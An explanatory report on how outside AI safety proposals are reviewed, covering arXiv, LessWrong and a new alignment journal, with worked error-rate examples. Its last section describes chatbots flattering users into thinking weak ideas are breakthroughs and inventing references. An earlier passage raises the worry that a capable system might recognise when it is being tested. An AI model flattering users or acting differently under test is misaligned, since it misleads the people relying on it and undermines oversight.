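# How AI safety proposals from outside AI research are reviewed

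## What is an outside safety proposal, and what does reviewing one involve?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Most people who do this work are researchers at AI companies, universities and non-profit organisations, and they mostly read one another's work. People outside this group, including philosophers, engineers, clinicians and the self-taught, also write proposals for making AI safe. An outside proposal is one whose author does not work in machine learning or at an AI safety organisation. A reviewer has to decide whether to read it, how closely, and what would count as a good reason to reject it.

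Michael Zibulevsky, a professor at the Technion in Israel, works on optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best option under constraints. In *Moti's Journey* (2026) he proposes raising an AI like a child in a Jewish home. The system, Moti, starts with almost no knowledge and a few built-in drives, such as a "security" variable that rises with steady contact with a caregiver. It passes through seven stages, from wordless attachment through stories and the basics of Torah to formal debate, and earns reward for admitting and repairing mistakes. Developers unlock further capabilities only after Moti has shown that it has learned the lessons. Zibulevsky says that this is a vision and that he has not implemented it.

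A friend of his looked for a reader on LessWrong, a public forum where many alignment researchers write. The friend's post, *An unconventional approach to AI alignment*, asked for one expert's brief judgement on whether to take the idea further or drop it. An automated filter rejected the post under a rule against text written or edited by a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI system behind chatbots). The rejection was based on the post's wording, not on the merits of the plan.

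In *Supertrust*, James Mazzu (2024) argued that permanent human control of a superintelligent system is probably unachievable, and that building systems around control teaches them distrust. In the forum discussion of the paper, one reader posted a picture of its only example chat. Mazzu replied that the strategy did not depend on that example, and that he should probably take it out if it had put the reader off the whole paper.

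Readers' reluctance to review outside proposals is understandable. Lorenz, writing for the group AI Safety Support, described how hard it is to get knowledgeable people to attend feedback sessions on other people's research, where the guests supply most of the value. A scheduled call feels like a bigger loss of time than a chance remark over lunch. Before agreeing to one, guests want some confidence in the project and the people behind it, which they don't have when the project is a stranger's. These sessions were for research by people already in or near the field, so outsiders presumably have even more trouble getting feedback.

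### Outside what?

People use "outsider" loosely, and the looseness hides some differences that matter for review.

Someone can be outside the discipline, without the training and habits of machine learning. *Why don’t most AI researcher engage with Less Wrong?* was written by an academic philosopher with no background in computer science, who thinks AI researchers are making serious mistakes that are visible from philosophy. The philosopher's advice is to learn the field's skills, meet its researchers and "pass their tests", partly because the tests are useful. For example, academics cannot read every blog they come across, so they use journal publication as a first filter.

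Someone with every relevant skill can still be outside the institutions, meaning the employers, training programmes, conferences and friendships through which people normally find readers for their work. In Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the independent researcher Alex Altair said that when he chooses people for a new team, somebody he knows is easy, but his reaction to a stranger from the internet is "Well, now I have to vet you." Who counts as an outsider also depends on who is judging. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment itself as "very fringe", so the people who now decide who gets into the field were for years outsiders to most of academia.

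Someone can also be outside the field's accepted assumptions while belonging to it in every other respect. Geoffrey Hinton is a pioneer of neural networks, a Nobel laureate and an emeritus professor at Toronto. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reported Hinton's proposal that developers stop trying to dominate AI and give it "maternal instincts" instead. He reasoned that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. In Rogelberg's account, Hinton offered no method for instilling the instinct, whereas Zibulevsky offers considerably more detail in his seven stages. But Fortune covered Hinton's version, and he was still expanding on it on Canadian radio in February 2026, according to TechCentral.ie (2026).

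An unconventional proposal is one that rests on concepts or methods the field's reviewers do not normally use, whoever wrote it. Hinton's is unconventional but is not an outside proposal. A philosopher's theorem in decision theory would be an outside proposal that is conventional. Zibulevsky's plan is both outside and unconventional, although he holds a university post and acknowledges a national research grant. These differences call for different remedies. An introduction helps a person who lacks contacts, and a co-author can supply missing technical skill, but neither helps much if reviewers reject the proposal's premise.

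### Four questions for a reviewer

Peer review is the assessment of a work by experts in its subject before somebody publishes or funds it. *An Alignment Journal*, written by the founders of a new journal for the field, describes peer review as a public good that uses scarce researcher time to sort new ideas, and says it is in short supply because individual reviewers gain little from doing it. It is also slow, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. So researchers post preprints, which are papers made public before peer review. A preprint establishes who wrote what and when, but when an outsider posts one, no expert has approved it and perhaps nobody else has read it.

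Editors reject many submissions without sending them to reviewers, which is called desk rejection. *The Alignment Journal*, the new journal's statement of scope, lists common grounds for it, including agenda and position essays "lacking a strong technical or conceptual contribution". *Moti's Journey* might well be rejected on that ground, though an editor could disagree.

A proposal that does reach an expert may face any of four questions.

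**Is it correct?** For a theorem, this means checking the proof. With many outside proposals, reviewers must first work out whether there is a claim definite enough to check. The new journal asks for arguments "precise enough to be wrong". Insiders do not always meet that standard either. The philosopher on LessWrong reported that many AI researchers found the forum's own alignment theories too vague even to disprove. *Moti's Journey* proposes a security variable, which an engineer could build to test whether a simple agent learns better with it. It is much harder to think of an experiment that would test its claim that sharing a room with a sibling agent will make betrayal "unthinkable".

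**Is it new?** Novelty decides who gets credit and saves reviewers from repeating old work, but it has little to do with whether an idea would keep anyone safe. Mazzu's case against permanent control came out about a year before Hinton's talk, which matters for credit but makes neither version more likely to work. Venues differ in how much novelty they expect. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, lists originality among the four assessment headings in its *Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) and accepts a new combination of known methods as original. The alignment journal does not strictly require novelty and will accept a good synthesis.

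Outsiders and insiders misunderstand each other most over whether a proposal addresses the real problem. Holtman quotes a speaker from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment non-profit, on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. The speaker complained that people outside the institute occasionally publish "solutions" that its staff had already considered and dismissed as "trivially failing to scale to powerful agents". On this view, the outsiders had not understood which difficulties came first. Holtman replied that he was one of those people. Such a dismissal may be right, and insiders will often have seen an idea before, but an author can do little with it unless the insiders have written down why they dropped the earlier version.

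Zibulevsky at least addresses problems the field recognises. He responds to points from Eliezer Yudkowsky's well-known list of reasons to expect alignment to fail, and he sees the danger that an AI might only act like a well-brought-up child. His safeguard is to test Moti in novel situations and when it appears to be unobserved. An obvious objection is that a capable system might recognise the test. A reviewer who raised this would be engaging with the proposal and giving the author a problem to fix.

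**Would relying on it be dangerous if it were wrong?** NeurIPS reviews papers under the headings of quality, clarity, significance and originality. The alignment journal's main criteria are correctness, insight and value to researchers, and it requires authors to display serious caveats prominently. Neither list covers what happens to people who trust work that turns out to be wrong. That omission is reasonable for most papers, since a wrong paper on image recognition mainly wastes other researchers' time, but it matters more for safety proposals. *You won't solve alignment without agent foundations* warns of systems that sound more or less aligned until they become smart enough to reflect, at which point they kill everyone. Even readers who don't share that forecast can worry that a flaw will stay hidden while it is still easy to fix.

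*Moti's Journey* shows how this question can differ from whether a proposal is correct. The plan reduces human involvement as Moti's values solidify. If they have only appeared to solidify, people will step back when the system is most capable. But Zibulevsky also suggests building small prototypes of the infant and toddler stages, and if those fail, a few months of work are lost. A reviewer could reasonably reject the plan as a basis for trusting an advanced AI and still recommend building the prototypes.

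### Two ways to get it wrong

A reviewer who passes a bad proposal makes a false acceptance. One who turns away a good proposal makes a false rejection.

When a reviewer rejects a good proposal, its author loses work and is probably discouraged, and everyone the idea would have protected is less safe. The reviewer loses nothing and will usually never learn of the mistake. The harm from accepting a bad proposal depends on the stage. If a quick first reading lets it through, an expert wastes some hours on it. If the final judgement lets it through and a developer relies on it, the harm falls on users and bystanders who had no say in the review. So it seems right for the first reading to be generous and the last one strict, although generosity uses up expert hours.

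An invented example shows how fast. Suppose 1,000 proposals arrive in a year and 10 of them are good. A quick reading passes 80% of the good ones and 5% of the bad. Then 8 good proposals get through along with 49.5 bad ones, on average, and the share of good ones in the pile is

$$\frac{0.80\times 10}{0.80\times 10+0.05\times 990}=\frac{8}{57.5}\approx 14\%$$

Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are good, and a screen rejects 95% of the bad ones and 2 of the good ones. About 86% of the proposals that pass are still bad, because bad proposals outnumbered good ones by 99 to 1. The screen rejects about 942 proposals in total, so reviewers are right 99.8% of the time when they say no. But people who submit good proposals face a one in five chance of rejection. Reviewers and submitters can therefore both describe their experience accurately and reach opposite views of the system.

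Now suppose the number of bad proposals doubles to 1,980, but the experts still have time for only 60 full readings a year. If more than 60 proposals get through, the experts choose 60 at random. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Good passed | Bad passed | Share good | Good ones an expert reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 proposals | 8 | 49.5 | 14% | 8 |
| Bad doubled, same quick reading | 8 | 99 | 7.5% | about 4.5 |
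| Bad doubled, hurried reading (passes 70% of good, 8% of bad) | 7 | 158 | 4% | about 2.5 |
| Bad doubled, stricter reading (passes 60% of good, 2.5% of bad) | 6 | 49.5 | 11% | 6 |

The experts now reach about half as many good proposals as before, or fewer if the first readers hurry, even though the number of good proposals hasn't changed and nobody has become less fair. Under these assumptions, being stricter is the best of the three responses, but it doubles the number of good proposals wrongly rejected at the first reading from 2 to 4.

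Review also takes longer as submissions approach reviewers' capacity. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) models human review as a queue in which the average time in review is $T = 1/(\mu - M)$, where $M$ is the number of papers arriving per year and $\mu$ is the number reviewers can handle. With 57.5 arrivals and capacity for 60, the average time in review is 0.4 years, or nearly five months. With 107 arrivals, the formula no longer applies because the queue grows without end. The model's benchmark case also assumes that flawed work that passes technical screening looks genuine to the next assessor, which is a reason not to treat passing a first reading as a partial endorsement.

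The hurried reader's higher error rates have some support from Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026). In *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, they assume that reviews get noisier as the load on reviewers rises, and they support this with submission data from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. In their model, doubling the noise lowers the average quality of accepted papers by 22%. They also show that a venue could sometimes do better by rejecting a few papers at random, unread, because the reviews of the rest would improve. That result needs noise to respond very sharply to load. They mostly use $\sigma_{\text{eff}}=\sigma\,\bar w^{8}$, where $\bar w$ is the share of papers that go to review, so removing one paper in ten cuts the noise by more than half. This seems generous, and they concede that the data are too thin for a precise estimate. It is much easier to believe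 that heavier loads make reviews noisier than that the effect is this large.

Review is easier at conferences than in the invented example because strong papers are not rare among conference submissions. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), who all list themselves as independent researchers, simulated review at NeurIPS, where submissions have more than tripled since 2021. In their model, the conference accepts 74% of papers that rank between the top 3% and the top 10%, and 5% of papers from the bottom half. Those rates are close to the invented ones, but only about one in ten accepted papers comes from the bottom half. They acknowledge that the model defines quality as whatever readers' judgements have in common, so a prejudice that every reader shares counts as quality. This limit matters a good deal for unconventional work, because the model would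 not count it as an error if all reviewers disliked a good proposal for the same bad reason.

More money could buy more expert hours, up to a point. The new journal's founders plan to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review and consider about $3,000 per paper reasonable, according to *An Alignment Journal*, a later post on its policies. At $3,000 each, fully reviewing the 57.5 proposals in the original example would cost about $172,000, or $22,000 for each of the eight good ones. After the bad proposals double, fully reviewing every surviving proposal would cost $321,000, or about $40,000 for each of the same eight.

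## Where can an outsider submit a proposal, and what must it pass before an expert reads it?

Experts have limited time for review, so most venues reject some proposals before an expert reads them. An outsider with a finished draft will probably think first of a preprint server, then of the forums where alignment researchers talk, and later of a journal, a conference or a funder.

### arXiv

arXiv is the free website where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and some neighbouring fields post preprints. People who have never met a researcher can now find their way there. Data & Society tells of a hike on which the son of Paul Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, asked a chatbot how to publicise "my new theory of the universe". A few prompts later he had a journal-style abstract, a complete paper with figures and references, and step-by-step instructions for submitting it to arXiv.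 Ginsparg had already been worrying about a graph of arXiv's rejection rate, which has risen since 2023.

arXiv does not do peer review. Volunteer moderators, who hold the highest degree in their fields, check that a submission looks like research their field would want. They may decline work that lacks originality or significance, work that needs heavy revision, and research proposals. *Moti's Journey*, which describes a system that nobody has built, is at some risk under that last heading. The moderators send no feedback, and authors may not contact them directly. An author can appeal, but arXiv sometimes wants a journal to accept the paper before it will consider the appeal, and it gives no reasons with the final decision. So an outsider whose paper arXiv declines learns very little from the experience.

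A newcomer to a subject area first needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author. Until 21 January 2026, an academic email address was enough by itself (Gault, 2026). The newcomer receives a six-character code during submission and sends it to a possible endorser, who must have posted enough papers in the area between three months and five years ago. arXiv asks endorsers to know the person or look at the paper, but not to read it closely or check that it is right. It also asks them to refuse if the author doesn't know the basic facts of the field or if the work has no connection with current research.

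The January change mostly hurt outsiders who work at universities. A philosophy lecturer could once qualify with a university email address, but now needs to find an endorser, as a self-taught engineer does. arXiv's advice to endorsers to refuse work disconnected from the field is a sensible guard against cranks, but many unconventional proposals also fit that description. Citing recent alignment papers can help an author find an endorser, because each paper's arXiv page shows which of its authors can endorse. arXiv discourages emailing many of them at once.

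For safety proposals, the endorsement rule matters less than a rule arXiv introduced a few months earlier. In late 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a result. 404 Media quoted arXiv's complaint that many submissions were "little more than annotated bibliographies". The section still accepts these papers if a journal or conference has already accepted them after peer review. Authors must send proof of acceptance, and without it arXiv will probably reject the paper, according to The Decoder.

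Most outside proposals are position papers, or resemble them enough that a moderator could treat them as such. People usually post preprints to get readers while they wait for peer review, or instead of going through it. An author must now have a position paper peer reviewed before posting it. The complaint about annotated bibliographies fits review articles much better than position papers, but the rule covers both.

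arXiv allows authors to use AI tools if they disclose significant use and take responsibility for everything in the paper. In May 2026 it spelled out the penalty for people who don't check the output. Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, announced a one-year ban, with conditions on whatever the author submits afterwards. In his words, as 404 Media reported them, the trigger is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what the model wrote. His examples were invented references and leftover remarks from the chatbot, such as a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gave much the same threshold to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Research-integrity campaigners welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times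 Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

This rule checks for carelessness, so it may reject a good theory over a single invented citation but will pass a worthless one that has real references and no stray chatbot remarks. That seems fair, since the author can avoid the penalty by looking up every reference, but people who work alone have no co-author to notice one they missed.

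arXiv's latest restriction, in force since 1 October 2026, limits each author to two new submissions per calendar month and three active at once. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog, Boboris (2026) reported that monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that the later batch generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions to the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over those two years. Dietterich explained that a fairly small share of authors send in many weak papers, and that everyone else's can wait days or weeks as a result. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

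Avasthi (2026), a supporter of preprints who wrote her reply with help from a chatbot, thinks the cap of two submissions a month is poorly targeted. It counts only the person who clicks "submit", so a business that produces fake papers can rotate its submitters. Rejected papers count towards the cap but papers withdrawn before publication don't, which encourages authors to withdraw anything doubtful. In her view, preprint servers exist partly for work that is "too early or too strange for anyone's scope". She would rather have software check papers, with faster processing for authors who attach their data, code and records of how they used AI.

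Avasthi is right that the cap is poorly targeted, but it should do little harm to the people this report is about. Someone with one proposal to post will rarely need a third submission in a month, and would benefit from a shorter queue. Her fast lane might be worse for them, because a philosophical argument has no data to attach. It is unclear whether the queue will get shorter. In October, the first month of the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, about 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month of data isn't enough to tell how many submissions arXiv would have received without the cap.

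SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, responded more bluntly by pausing submissions of papers about AI. The pause keeps out even careful papers on the topic, whereas an author can comply with a rule against invented references by checking the references.

### The forums

LessWrong accepts posts from anyone who opens an account, but its moderators screen a newcomer's first post before it appears. The site published a rule on LLM text in March 2025 and revised it in March 2026. In the original version, the site asked people who wrote with AI help to spend at least one minute on every 50 words and to leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand. At that rate, a 5,000-word essay would take at least 100 minutes.

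But a filter cannot count those minutes, so it has to judge by the wording, which is why the request for a reader of Zibulevsky's plan failed. Rejected authors get a stock notice. One version says that new users have been submitting a large amount of work that relies on LLMs, most of which falls below the site's standards. Another, for essays on AI, suggests trying again with a short piece that makes the strongest argument, and says that this differs from academic norms. LessWrong also keeps a public list of rejected posts, so people who suspect the moderators of rejecting good ideas can check.

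A reasonable objection to the filter is that it can wrongly reject people who think in another language, such as Hebrew or Portuguese, and have a legitimate reason to let a chatbot fix their English. The result may look just like a submission with no thought behind it. The moderators defend the filter with a claim about averages, which doesn't help an author whose work is an exception. Still, this is one of the easier wrongful rejections to fix, because rewriting the piece by hand may be enough. But the author may give up after mistaking a judgment of the prose for a judgment of the idea.

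The Effective Altruism Forum, which many of the same people read, has taken a milder approach. It introduced automatic labels in July 2026, and labelled posts remain available to read.

The Alignment Forum, which shares its posts and software with LessWrong, admits members by invitation. Everyone else posts on LessWrong, where a Forum member or moderator may promote the piece to the Forum. If nobody does, the author may never learn whether an expert read it and was unimpressed or no expert saw it.

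Getting a proposal onto a forum therefore doesn't guarantee that an expert will review it. The Alignment Journal plans of April 2026 describe feedback on such sites as very uneven, with deep expert review often missing "for anything but the very most popular work". An unfamiliar idea from an unknown author is unlikely to be that popular soon after it is posted.

### The Alignment Journal

The journal began by inviting selected papers, then opened submissions in October 2026, as promised. *The Alignment Journal* announced the change on 22 October. Anyone may now submit, in any format and at any time of year.

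The Alignment Journal covers the scientific foundations of understanding, predicting and steering AI systems. Under its statement of scope, a paper's claims should still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark were deleted from the paper. A theorem or a sufficiently precise conceptual argument would qualify. This scope suits philosophers better than most other outsiders. The welcome topics include moral philosophy, metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true) and decision theory, and the journal's website lists the philosopher Seth Lazar among its eight senior editors. But the journal is currently unlikely to review work on human-AI interaction, cognitive science, or the ethics, governance and social effects of AI. A clinician's proposal to apply a hospital safety practice to AI could easily fall into one of those categories.

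Negative results are also welcome, including counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and failed attempts at formalisation if the author can explain why they failed. An outsider who has found a flaw in a well-known alignment argument may do better here by describing the flaw than by proposing a replacement argument.

The journal accepts papers on three main criteria.

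- **Correctness** means that the claims are "worthy of belief". Proofs have to hold, methods have to be rigorous and arguments sound, and results that others can't easily reproduce count for less.
- **Insight** means that the paper improves our principled understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score usually doesn't qualify.
- **Value** means that some alignment researchers, at least, should have nothing better to read at the moment.

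The value criterion will probably be the hardest for outsiders to meet, because while they can check a proof alone, they will find it hard to judge what a group of strangers most needs to read this month without having talked to any of them. According to the statement, it isn't enough for a paper to be useful to someone at some time.

Most of the journal's common grounds for desk rejection concern faults in insiders' work, such as benchmark papers, capability tests with no new theory, and attacks and defences that don't engage with theory. The grounds most relevant to outside proposals are the weak agenda and position essays already mentioned, surveys without deep synthesis, and training techniques with no underlying principle.

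A paper that passes screening goes to an action editor, or sometimes stays with a senior editor, who looks for reviewers. The journal then lists the paper publicly and lets researchers nominate themselves to review it. Authors may also suggest reviewers, although editors typically invite at most one of them. Self-nomination could help an unconventional paper, because the one person in the field who cares about its subject can volunteer. It could also leave the paper waiting if nobody does. In late October the website listed four papers under review, with three of their nine reviewer places filled. Three of the papers had formal results about agents or human values. The fourth was a critical survey of methods for controlling superintelligent AI, so editors do send out papers without a theorem.

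Reviewers get paid, which ought to matter most for papers that nobody would read as a favour. The April plans give a starting formula of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with $100 more for each week that the review arrives before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper that arrives a week early would earn

$$100+(20\times 20)+100=\$600$$

A reviewer who submitted an excellent review of the same paper two weeks early would earn $1,200, plus $300 for writing the reviewer abstract, a public summary that appears beside the author's own. The reviewer abstract is a few paragraphs long and covers the paper's strengths, its weaknesses, how it relates to earlier work, and who should read it.

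The founders tested reviewer abstracts on the proceedings of a 2025 alignment conference, paying $100 for each, and found less friction between authors and reviewers than they had expected. In one abstract, Daniel Herrmann warns that people "expecting novel mathematical results may find the proofs anticlimactic" in a decision theory paper by Abram Demski. He also credits the paper with clarifying a concept and explains which of its assumptions suit one family of decision theories better than another. A reply like that could be very useful to an outsider, but only accepted papers get a reviewer abstract. The discussion of a rejected paper stays confidential between the author, the editors and the reviewers, though anyone who saw the paper on the public list can tell that it was never published. A rejected author can appeal to the full board of senior editors.

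The journal lets authors and reviewers use LLMs without limit, provided they take responsibility for the result. A chatbot-polished draft therefore faces different rules at each of the three main venues covered so far. LessWrong's filter may reject it for its style, while arXiv asks authors to disclose LLM use and penalizes them for unchecked errors.

Each submission to the journal must already be public, under the author's name, on one of five preprint servers: arXiv, SSRN, ECCC, PhilPapers or PsyArXiv. The journal makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't permit, and asks authors to explain this in a note to the editor.

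### Conferences, The Unjournal and funders

Anyone can submit to a machine-learning conference, but the volume of submissions is again a difficulty. NeurIPS accepted roughly a quarter of the papers in its main track in 2025. AAAI, a general AI conference, accepted fewer than one in five for its 2026 meeting. That meeting also had a special track on AI alignment, and the call for papers, which Language Log's *Alignment* reproduces, listed value alignment and reward modelling among its topics. Essays are better suited to the position-paper tracks at NeurIPS and at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. arXiv counts acceptance to those tracks as peer review, but generally not acceptance to a workshop, which is a smaller meeting that runs alongside a conference and is easier to get into.

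The Reinforcement Learning Journal publishes the papers of a conference on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. In October it began taking submissions all year so that editors can look for reviewers who know the topic. Conferences assign all their reviewers at once, and the journal (2026) says that matching therefore depends on who is available, not necessarily on who knows the subject. It judges papers largely on technical correctness, so a small experiment with Zibulevsky's security variable would fit there far better than his whole plan. An engineer with a similar idea might consider which part of it could stand alone as a paper.

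The Unjournal pays for independent expert evaluations of work that is already public, but doesn't publish papers itself. It posts the evaluations, signed or unsigned, with ratings and the author's response, which is about as good a reply as an outsider could hope for. Authors remain free to publish elsewhere. Anyone can suggest research, including their own, and The Unjournal offers prizes to people who suggest something it goes on to evaluate. Its *Research candidates for evaluation* lists economics, quantitative social science, forecasting and policy research, with AI governance among the areas it covers. An economist's model of how liability rules affect AI developers would therefore have a chance, but a theory of machine conscience almost certainly wouldn't. The list also shows scores from 0 to 100, some produced by an AI model, which estimate how useful an evaluation would be, not how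 good the research is.

Funders are a natural choice for unfinished ideas, because a grant application describes work that nobody has done yet. arXiv might decline the same plan for being a research proposal. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with grants of up to £1 million, and sought applicants from fields such as economics, cognitive science and theoretical computer science as well as machine learning. But applicants have to convince a funder that they can do the work, which is difficult for someone with no record in the field and no collaborator who has one.

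### One essay, several sets of rules

Suppose Ruth, an invented lecturer in moral philosophy, writes a 20-page essay about AI systems that make promises. She argues that developers who want a system to accept every correction should not also train it to keep its promises, because a promise means little if a later order can cancel it. She has never published in computer science. The arguments are hers, though she used a chatbot to tidy the paragraphs.

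She starts with arXiv, because the papers she cites are there. Her university email address is no longer enough to let her submit, so she asks a researcher who wrote one of those papers to endorse her. The researcher doesn't know her and doesn't reply, but a second one agrees. Because her essay is a computer science position paper, the moderators then ask for proof that a journal or conference has accepted it. She has no such proof, so they decline the essay, which still counts as one of her two submissions for the month.

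She next submits the post to LessWrong, where the filter rejects it because of the tidied paragraphs. She rewrites it in her own slightly untidy English and cuts it to 2,000 words about her strongest argument, and the moderators approve it. Eleven people comment, including one who usefully tells her that this is the problem of corrigibility under another name. No one promotes the post to the Alignment Forum.

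An outsider who wants a formal review of an essay can submit it to the Alignment Journal, but the journal won't review it until a preprint server has posted it. arXiv won't post the essay until peer reviewers have accepted it, so the outsider would need to use a different preprint server.

The journal's instructions give the philosopher two options. She can post her essay on PhilPapers, an index and archive for philosophy, which is one of the five servers and a suitable place for a moral philosopher's work. Or she can use the exception for types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't permit, and explain in her note to the editor that arXiv doesn't accept position papers. An engineer or a nurse with a similar essay would have a weaker case for posting it on PhilPapers and might have to rely on the exception.

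The editor then decides whether her essay is one of the position essays that the journal declines without sending to reviewers. Her first version might be, because a system obviously can't both obey an order to break a promise and keep the promise. The essay becomes interesting if she can weaken each requirement and show that they still conflict. For example, the system might only have to obey corrections that its developers give in good faith, and only have to keep promises that harm nobody. She can work this out at her desk for free. If the weaker requirements still conflict, she has something close to an impossibility result, which the journal says it wants. Otherwise, she has learned that her thesis was wrong.

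How she describes the essay also matters, because the same text could be presented as moral philosophy or as the ethics of AI. The journal especially welcomes essays on moral philosophy but is unlikely to review ones on the ethics of AI.

She could try a conference's position-paper track instead. Acceptance there would meet arXiv's requirement but complicate a later submission to the journal, which takes conference work only if the author has substantially expanded it. So she has to choose where she most wants the essay to appear before any expert has given her an opinion on it.

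If she chooses the journal and two reviewers recommend the essay, she can go back to arXiv with proof of acceptance. She would still need an endorser if the first person she asked never answered, but she could now ask a reviewer who signed the paper's public abstract. That reviewer will have read the paper closely and may well have posted enough papers on arXiv to endorse her.

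## Can AI models judge a safety proposal?

An outsider who can't get an expert to read a proposal can get an answer from a chatbot within a minute, and it will probably be encouraging. LLMs tend to agree with their users and praise them, which is called sycophancy. Over a long conversation, this can convince someone that a weak idea is a breakthrough.

### How a weak idea comes to look like a discovery

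Suppose a retired engineer named Tom thinks an AI system would stay safe if a controller held down its "harm score", much as a governor limits an engine's speed. He describes the idea to a chatbot, which calls it promising. Tom reasonably gives this some weight, since the chatbot can draw on more science than he knows. When he asks for help making the idea precise, the chatbot writes equations and a short program. The idea now looks like research, but Tom can't check the equations. The chatbot also bases each reply on the whole conversation, so the more Tom reveals his hopes, the more they shape its answers.

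After a while, Tom asks the chatbot whether he is fooling himself, and it replies that his doubts show how rigorous he is. When a friend raises an objection, Tom pastes it into the conversation and gets a fluent rebuttal. He writes to a dozen researchers and nobody answers, so he learns nothing about whether the idea is sound. He has now spent months on it, and the chatbot has explained away every criticism he has faced.

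*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a 2025 post by the LessWrong user eggsyntax, describes this trap and lists warning signs, including a conversation of more than eight turns, no earlier peer-reviewed work in the area, and words such as "recursive", "quantum" and "coherence". In the comments, eggsyntax offered a "wild guess", based on reading such work, that LLMs have increased the number of people with mistaken breakthroughs about tenfold. Nobody seems to have a proper count.

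The post recommends three checks.

1. Ask a different model, from a new account or with memory turned off. Give it the write-up without saying whose it is, and ask whether the work is valid, whether it is new and whether the mathematics is right. Decide beforehand how much the answer will count. Don't take a critical answer back to the first chatbot, which will probably argue it away.
2. Turn the idea into a specific numerical prediction, register the prediction publicly, and then run an experiment that could prove it wrong.
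3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, link to the results, and politely ask people for feedback.

Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that plenty of good science involves no hypothesis or no experiment, and that newcomers might feel the second check was there to keep them out. He would rather ask whether they know the state of the art and have worked to make the idea useful to other scientists. Eggsyntax largely agreed, but worried that people who had been fooled would decide they were the exception. Steiner's objection seems stronger for safety proposals than for physics. Zibulevsky could test his security variable on a simple agent, but Ruth's essay on promises makes no numerical prediction, so she can only look for cases where her argument fails.

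Another commenter pointed out that a result can be correct and new and still interest nobody. They suggested asking the model what objections particular experts would raise and having it search for earlier work. A model is more likely to call an idea new than to report that a search found nothing. These requests could help outsiders with the Alignment Journal's value criterion.

The first check isn't very reliable either. One commenter tried it on a deliberately cranky essay arguing that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised the essay lavishly, GPT-5 Thinking was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the commenter's opinion. Newer models have replaced all three, but it still seems wise to ask more than one model. Some commenters also get franker answers by saying they found the idea on the internet.

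### References that don't exist

A chatbot that helps write a paper may invent some of the references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, SSRN, the biology preprint server bioRxiv and the journal archive PubMed Central. They searched for each cited title in two large databases. They then used an LLM to remove non-academic sources and clean up titles that their software had misread, and looked up the remainder on Google Scholar.

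Some references had no match even before chatbots existed, usually because of formatting errors or obscure sources. So the team estimated the number of invented references from the rise in the unmatched share above its earlier level, without labeling any individual reference as invented. For 2025 they estimate 146,932 invented references across the four collections, assuming that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. In August the rate was 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% (about one reference in 52) on SSRN.

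In most papers with invented references, only a small proportion of the references are invented. These papers come disproportionately from people working alone or in small teams, and from authors with short publication records. On arXiv, their last-named authors had 62% fewer earlier papers than people who published comparable work. Many outsiders fit that description, so a reviewer who looks for invented references will probably find more of them in outside proposals.

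An invented reference is some evidence against a paper's argument, because it shows that the author didn't check it, and people who are careless in one place tend to be careless in others. Papers that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of invented references found in papers they accepted. But Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of invented references get past the moderators, many of them in otherwise ordinary papers. Looking up every title would catch these, but it would miss real papers cited for claims they don't support, which the team believes is a more common problem.

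### AI on the reviewer's side

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-designed experiment on AI-assisted reviewing, in which people still judged the papers. At the ICLR 2025 conference, where reviewers wrote 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers, the researchers randomly assigned each paper to have none, half or all of its reviews checked by a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The system looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks, and sent the reviewer private suggestions, which they could ignore.

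Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers compared the original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, though the team had picked those cases from reviewers who adopted most of the suggestions. Acceptance rates were 32.3% with feedback and 30.8% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

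Unconventional work would benefit most from the check for misunderstandings, since reviewers are more likely to misread concepts they don't normally use. But the system rarely flagged misunderstandings, because its designers had required it to be certain and to quote the passage the reviewer had missed. Nearly all its advice was therefore about vagueness.

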